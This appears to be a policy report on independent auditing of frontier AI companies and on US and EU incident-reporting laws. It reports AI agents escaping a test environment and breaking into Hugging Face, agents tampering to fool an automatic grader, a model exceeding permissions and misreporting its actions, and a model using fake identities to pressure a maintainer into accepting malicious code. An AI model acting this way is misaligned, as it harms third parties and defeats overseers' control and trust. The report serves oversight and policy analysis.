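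The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. They would also examine AI that a company uses only internally. An auditor who looks only at products on sale could declare them safe while the company's own staff use a stronger model with fewer restrictions.

Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much confidence they deserve. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine more of the company.

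| Level | How an auditor might check the claim | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Test the filter in one product and read the documents the company supplies | The best of existing practice |
| AAL-2 | Also interview engineers, compare the filter's logs with the traffic, and ask which internal models run without it | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| AAL-3 | Collect most of the evidence independently, across all the company's relevant systems | Not yet feasible |
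| AAL-4 | Also rule out that the company faked the logs or showed the auditor a different system | Not yet feasible |

The limits of AAL-1 matter because Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for every frontier developer. An honest company might well discover a broken filter during such an audit, but a dishonest one could probably pass. At AAL-4 the auditor must be able to rule out any deception serious enough to change the conclusion, and nobody yet has the tools to do that for a large AI company. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies and governments to fund early trials and research into such tools.

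A company can change a model or its filters the day after an audit ends. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when they change. Periodic audits would cover things that change slowly, such as how the company makes decisions, while software would monitor its products all the time. Both are useful because faults vary in length. An auditor who checks the right filter on one random day a year has a 92% chance of doing so during an eleven-month gap like the one Anthropic disclosed, but only a 4% chance during a two-week gap.

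Brundage and colleagues propose keeping auditors independent by making them disclose their financial ties and by standardising their contracts, so that a company could not shop for a lenient auditor. People who move between AI companies and audit firms would face a waiting period. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of only checking the company's, and the company could correct factual mistakes but not influence the conclusions. The full findings would go to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator, and the public would get a shortened version.

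They are less definite about who should pay, and say only that alternatives to payment by the audited company need urgent study. The Gujarat experiment tested one alternative, a central fund with randomly assigned auditors, but pollution auditors could all be given the same simple task, and many were qualified to do it. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the American board that oversees company accountants.

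Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or audit AI, including METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, so their employers could gain from the demand the proposal would create. This is a reason to want the quality checks that Brundage and colleagues recommend, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

### Who sets the terms

Developers and evaluators disagree about who should decide what an outsider examines. In the process the Frontier Model Forum describes, the developer runs its own tests first, then decides whether outsiders would help, when to bring them in and how deeply they should look. A limited check of the developer's results might be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, but for a model near one, the developer might also ask outsiders to use their own methods.

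This approach puts scarce experts where the developer, which usually knows its model best, thinks they are most useful. But the developer also decides whether its model is near a dangerous threshold. If its own tests are faulty, it may conclude that it doesn't need the outsiders who could have found the fault. The Forum presents its paper as a description of current practice, not a standard, and says that outside assessment complements internal work without replacing it.

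AEF-1, a standard that a group of evaluators including METR and Transluce published in late 2025, sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and openness about how the evaluation was done. An evaluator that accepts less can still do useful research, but should not claim that the work meets the standard. Shared conditions also help evaluators negotiate with developers, because others that follow the standard won't offer to do the job on worse terms. But the standard can't make a company invite evaluators, and meeting it is little evidence that a particular test was good.

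### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's claims, under terms that varied from review to review. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined an argument that two Claude models had a very low, but not negligible, risk of acting on their own in ways that could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic showed METR redacted and unredacted drafts. METR acknowledged that its methods at the time would not have worked against a developer that tried to game the review.

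In 2026 Anthropic gave METR two versions of a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, the first dated 11 February and the second received on 3 March. METR (2026) reviewed both, described how its reviews differed, and said it expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later version. It promised another review if the published changes affected its opinion. Without that promise, a company could win approval for one document and publish another.

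METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on the automation of AI research. METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could do all the work itself.

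The speed of research matters here because a company that improves its models faster has less time to find and repair each model's weaknesses, and because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for such acceleration. Research speed is also a good test of auditing, since most of the evidence is inside the company.

Anthropic wrote two versions of its August 2026 risk report, one for the public and one that METR could read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. It was less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated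 that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which mattered a great deal because the estimate was so close to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The timing doesn't prove that METR's review caused the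 announcement.

METR could make these corrections because it had unusually good access. Bot Mutiny reports that from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR studied records of the unreleased models and did not ask to try them, so this was more an audit of evidence than a test. By Brundage and colleagues' definitions, METR's access was arguably closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1, but the audit covered only one question.

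The main result of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was that most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was that a score combining many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

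The unreleased models noticeably affected this estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could explain the rise as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Adding the internal models makes that explanation much harder to defend. An outsider who relied on public releases would have had weaker evidence of a lasting change, and would have got it later.

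Readers can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not already public. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

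That reason is plausible, because a description of what speeds up AI research would help anyone who does it. It is also convenient, because it covers nearly everything an outsider would need to disagree. METR partly addressed this problem by securing the right to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so readers can at least tell how far they have to trust METR.

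Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. It cancelled the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The published accounts include no claim that the result would have been embarrassing, but a company that can cancel a check after it has begun can prevent embarrassing findings from being made, leaving nothing to redact.

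METR's lighter reviews had different limits. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only Anthropic's internal report as evidence, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A review with no redactions can therefore rest on much less evidence than a heavily redacted one, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of an auditor's freedom.

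In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, published six weeks before METR's November assessment, Cotra (2026) argued against this kind of dependence on an evaluator's judgment. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing for herself. She says companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague for anyone to verify, so outsiders should concentrate on producing evidence. If they publish it, other companies can copy safety methods that work, independent scientists can join the argument, and everyone can see which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly. She thinks METR came fairly close to this in an August investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, although it did not publish the prompts it used.

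Her argument is stronger for questions about danger than for some questions about security. Scientists need METR's evidence to judge whether AI research has doubled in speed, but they can learn that a jailbreak exists and how often it succeeds without having the jailbreak itself.

### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that the decision followed concerns researchers raised during internal testing. OpenAI had expected to add the model to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, to do more complex work with less human help.

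Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One measured whether it stayed within its permissions, and the other whether it reported its actions. An assistant that exceeds its permissions has a dangerous flaw even if no attacker is involved. If it also misreports what it did, its user may not find out until the damage is done.

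OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that insiders can catch a serious problem before release and act on it, even when that means giving up a product launch. They had the model first, and their employer could stop the release. Outside testers have had to rely on others to act. CAISI needed OpenAI to fix ChatGPT Agent, and the researchers who tested Volkswagen's cars needed a regulator to act on their findings. An outside tester who found the same problems in Astra would have had to persuade OpenAI to give up the launch.

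OpenAI chose both the tests and the passing standard, and outsiders learn that a model failed only if the company or a journalist tells them. They can't see how many models narrowly passed, or whether OpenAI would have made the same decision about an equally worrying result under more commercial pressure. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and the earlier model's failure is little evidence that Astra deserved to pass. An auditor could compare the two models' results and check whether the standard had changed.

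METR and Redwood found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring, an example of how a company can be good at one kind of check and miss things in another. Staff who test a new model against its predecessor know what to compare, but they may be less likely to question a monitoring system they helped build and use every day.

### Leaks, dependence and false assurance

Giving outsiders better access also gives attackers another place to look for a company's secrets. METR, which works with several competing developers, had two security incidents in the first half of 2026. In March, attackers stole a key and used it to run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes nobody got sensitive information in either incident. It treated both as near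 misses and spent more on security afterwards.

A company can limit this risk by keeping the most sensitive material on its own premises and showing it to only some auditors. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI system summarise data that a company won't show directly. This would protect the data, but auditors would have to trust the summarising system, which may be one of the company's own models.

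Tests can also cause incidents. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities during a test by the UK AI Security Institute and used them to pressure a real software maintainer on GitHub to accept malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of harm. Testers who give an agent internet access therefore need some of the precautions they expect of the developer.

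The staff time needed to audit a single question looks manageable. METR's work at Anthropic took about 27 weeks of one person's time. Repeating it twice a year at four companies would take around 220 weeks of work, or about five people working all year. But those five people would cover only one question, while Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four broad kinds of risk. The Frontier Model Forum says few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. Rerunning a company's tests also takes a lot of computing power, and outsiders may not be able to rerun them exactly if the methods are secret.

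More evaluators are entering the field. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced what the company calls employee-like access for METR. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and is in early talks with others. It says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine. But with more evaluators available, companies can choose the friendliest one unless the standardised contracts that Brundage and colleagues propose are also adopted.

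Refusing payment removes only part of an evaluator's dependence on the company it evaluates. METR took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator that needs a company's permission for its next study has a reason to avoid offending that company, as did Gujarat auditors who needed their next fee.

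*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it isn't. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. Gyges also considers METR too small, and points out that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but a bank can't remove those supervisors.

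METR's record answers some of this criticism. A captured auditor would not have told readers in May that Anthropic had not supported its conclusion, or in November that the company might already have crossed its own threshold. The criticism about authority is harder to answer. METR could publicise the loss of the computing-power check, but only a law or a binding contract could have given it the power to insist on the check.

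An audit can also make people too confident. Customers may take "METR reviewed this" to mean that a model is safe, when METR reviewed only the argument in one section of a document. Cotra adds that developers may have trained their models to do well on safety benchmarks without making them safer, and an auditor's confirmation of such a score would be accurate but not very reassuring. Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels would help if companies had to publish the level with the verdict. A customer could then see that an AAL-1 audit had depended largely on the company's own information.

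## What does the law require before and after an attack?

Anthropic could cancel METR's check of its computing power because the arrangement was voluntary. But laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois require AI companies to publish certain other information before they release a model and to report certain serious incidents afterwards. These laws require much less of a company that has only learned of a vulnerability.

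### Before release

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which has applied since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, protect unreleased models from theft, use outside evaluators and respond to incidents. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. About every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally.

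The law sets no minimum standard for how developers manage catastrophic risks. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they only have to describe whether and how they do so. A company could comply with a framework in which it promises very little, but the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework.

Outsiders have trouble telling whether companies keep them. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI broke the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI said it had complied, and the attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

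New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same frameworks and release reports as California's law, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

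Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, according to another Morrison Foerster analysis, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's legislature passed a bill requiring annual audits, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

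The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. All providers must document their models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must notify the Commission, attack the model to find its weaknesses (red teaming), reduce the risks and protect the model from theft. The provider's own staff can do much of the red teaming.

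### On learning of a vulnerability

In December 2026, none of these laws generally requires a company to tell a regulator, its customers or the public about a vulnerability that a researcher has reported privately and nobody has exploited, like the one Aim reported in Copilot.

The most relevant law is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most software and hardware sold in Europe. It covers AI programming assistants that customers install, but generally not chatbots that people reach only through a website. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a vulnerability in their product once there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) points out that they generally don't have to report a newly discovered bug.

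More of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to repair vulnerabilities without delay, have a policy for coordinated disclosure and publish information about the vulnerabilities they have fixed. These duties would force a company to disclose even a vulnerability nobody had exploited, though only after repairing it. They would probably do little about jailbreaks, because it is doubtful that jailbreaks count as product vulnerabilities and a developer may never be able to say that one is fixed.

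A good reason not to make companies report every unfixed vulnerability to a government is that the resulting list would tempt attackers and intelligence agencies. Dozens of security experts raised this objection in 2023 even to the narrower duty to report exploited vulnerabilities. But the objection doesn't apply to telling the public about a vulnerability after everyone has the fix.

Mayoral-Vilches has a different objection to waiting for exploitation. If AI agents constantly attack every exposed product, they will either leave signs of exploitation everywhere or leave too few for anyone to be sure. Mayoral-Vilches recommends AI security agents as the remedy, and works for Alias Robotics, which develops them. The Glasswing figures suggest that exploitation is still unusual enough to be a useful trigger.

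American state laws offer even less at this stage. In California, a developer that learns of a universal jailbreak for weapons advice doesn't have to report it until the jailbreak contributes to a catastrophe. Even if someone steals a model's parameters, the developer has to report the theft only if it leads to death or injury. SB 53 does bar companies from punishing staff responsible for managing such risks if they tell the attorney general about company activities they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The law gives outside researchers no comparable protection.

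### After an incident

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
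| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and hardware sold in the EU | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for details, then a final report | National response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, from December 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
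| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation |

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to submit their final report on a vulnerability within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The Act's article on fines doesn't apply until December 2027, so a manufacturer that ignores the reporting duty before then risks little under that Act.

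The AI Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The requirement to report such incidents "without undue delay" is vague, but a voluntary code of practice that several large developers have signed sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

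*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the three state laws define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four kinds require actual harm: death or injury after someone gains access to a model's parameters, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

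These laws define a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The theft from Binance cost six times the damage threshold but would probably not qualify, because human criminals were directing it. If it did qualify, the model's developer, not Binance, would have to report it.

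A developer reporting an incident to California has to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, although officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From 2027, the public will get an annual summary without company names. This confidentiality may make companies more willing to report, but a competitor with the same flaw may learn nothing useful.

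The American fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.01% of revenue, while a 3% fine is $300 million. New York's original bill had penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, but the final version reduced them, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

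In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later published a technical report with these dates.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about the agents, and staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | Another alert leads staff to a serious compromise of an internal system, which they take offline |
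| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume with new protections |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an unknown attacker has broken in |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert about unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It said its own AI tools had helped it detect and investigate the attack, according to *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026). On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. Three days later, the two companies compared evidence and realised they were probably investigating the same incident. Attribution therefore took four days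 from Hugging Face's announcement, and seven to nine days from the break-in.

Identifying the attacker could have taken much longer. Hugging Face knew what the attacker had done to its systems, but only OpenAI had records of what its own agents were doing. If OpenAI had ignored the 19 July alert, as it had largely set aside the 27 June one, Hugging Face might have spent weeks looking for a human attacker.

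OpenAI had at least two weeks' warning before the break-in, and in May one of its teams had seen agents get internet access they weren't allowed to have. The people responsible for detecting incidents did not realize how important some of this was. OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". As at Anyscale and Cline, somebody knew about part of the problem before the harm occurred. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) adds that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test.

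Faster reporting laws would not have helped much, because the long delay came before OpenAI made the connection, and no reporting deadline starts until a company knows it has something to report. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, told Hugging Face that day and told the public the next day. If it had been obliged to report from 20 July, a 24-hour deadline would have expired on 21 July, a 72-hour deadline on 23 July and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August.

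California did not require a report. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Arnold and Llerena had been more cautious in July. They thought the incident might fit parts of the definition that covers deceptive models, but doubted that it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They also noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

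On 26 August, more than two weeks after Snow spoke, METR reported that at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 agent records it reviewed showed clear signs of small-scale tampering by the agents. The tampering was apparently meant to fool an automatic grader, not people, and the doubt about catastrophic risk remains. But the state had announced its answer before the most relevant evidence was public. Arnold and Llerena object that, under these laws, a developer may have to investigate an incident thoroughly just to learn whether it must report it.

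They propose requiring companies to report unexpected dangerous abilities and serious security failures before anyone gets hurt. Existing reports are so short that a broader duty would add little work for companies. Regulators would also need the power to investigate and ask follow-up questions. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to assess less if only a risk assessment triggers a duty to report, so the law should also set a minimum level of assessment.

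In August, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53 by extending it to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Its proposal covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise confidential information. That would include an incident like the one at Hugging Face, but not a universal jailbreak that nobody has used. Critics suspected that OpenAI was also advertising how powerful its unreleased models were. Even if they are right, the amendment would fill a gap in the law.

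### The investigation OpenAI allowed

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had planned two days, but OpenAI invited them back and supplied more data after they pointed out gaps.

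OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first warning signs in May and the agents' later activity in OpenAI's own systems. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

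The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. But they could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. The Decoder reports that, under METR's own standard, investigators should be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, and search the training data for similar incidents.

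The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read them. The same model had powered most of the remaining agents in the attack. METR acknowledged that the model made mistakes, that its output tended to reflect the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and that it could have misled the investigators without their noticing. OpenAI did not pay METR, but gave it free use of the model, worth about $400,000.

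METR also admitted that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. An aviation investigator doesn't need the manufacturer's invitation. Under these terms, METR could explain the agents' behaviour well, but it could not determine whether OpenAI responded properly to what it knew, which is the question most relevant to security law.

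California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who is not bound by OpenAI's terms, has announced an investigation. Mission Local reports that members of Congress have also demanded records, with little success.

### The response from Brussels

Europe has responded more slowly but potentially more forcefully. In October, the Commission's AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. The Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, so the Commission is asking about some of what METR had to leave out.

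Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission may open formal investigations in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A decision in December would come about five months after OpenAI admitted its role.

The companies may have a legal defence. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and that some lawyers doubt the Act covers these incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

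The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, although OpenAI would presumably reply that it never meant to test its agents on Hugging Face. About 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product, so OpenAI can't easily describe the whole incident as research on an unreleased model. If the exemption does apply, Europe's rules would be weakest during tests of a developer's most capable models, which often run without the usual safeguards.

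### Who should do the checking

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could have models evaluated and block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would give the regulator these powers without setting binding federal safety standards for developers to meet.
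- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions.

Only the SAFE AI Act would have given the government its own people inside OpenAI before July. Requiring approval before release would not have prevented the incident, because the main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

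Unlike METR, government evaluators can see classified information about threats, and companies can't turn them away for asking awkward questions. But they need expertise that many governments lack, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that American states could handle national security risks alone. Some governments also share the NSA's conflict of interest over vulnerabilities.

Private auditors could add expertise faster. Illinois will be the first state to test this, and a government could go further by licensing auditors and revoking licences for poor work. But developers may choose and pay lenient auditors, as factory owners did in Gujarat. An annual audit could also easily have missed OpenAI's problem, which grew from odd behaviour in May to an attack in July.

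Voluntary commitments can start immediately. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to share models with the government for evaluation before release, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment, launched their own hack* (2026). KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in September the lawmakers who wrote the three state laws called on the leading companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact. Most of what the public knows about the Hugging Face incident also comes from companies that were not required to publish it.

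The voluntary approach penalises candour because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, a company that describes its failures attracts more scrutiny than one that stays silent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents in the summer of 2026, and two of them now face possible EU investigations. Another developer with a similar incident could reasonably decide to keep quiet unless the law required it to report.

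These approaches can be combined. The government could decide what needs investigating and compel the company to cooperate, while private specialists do much of the technical work. In the Hugging Face case, METR had the specialists but needed somebody with the authority to extend the investigation back to May.

Congress is unlikely to provide that authority soon. Any bill it hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced in the new Congress. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it that January, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.
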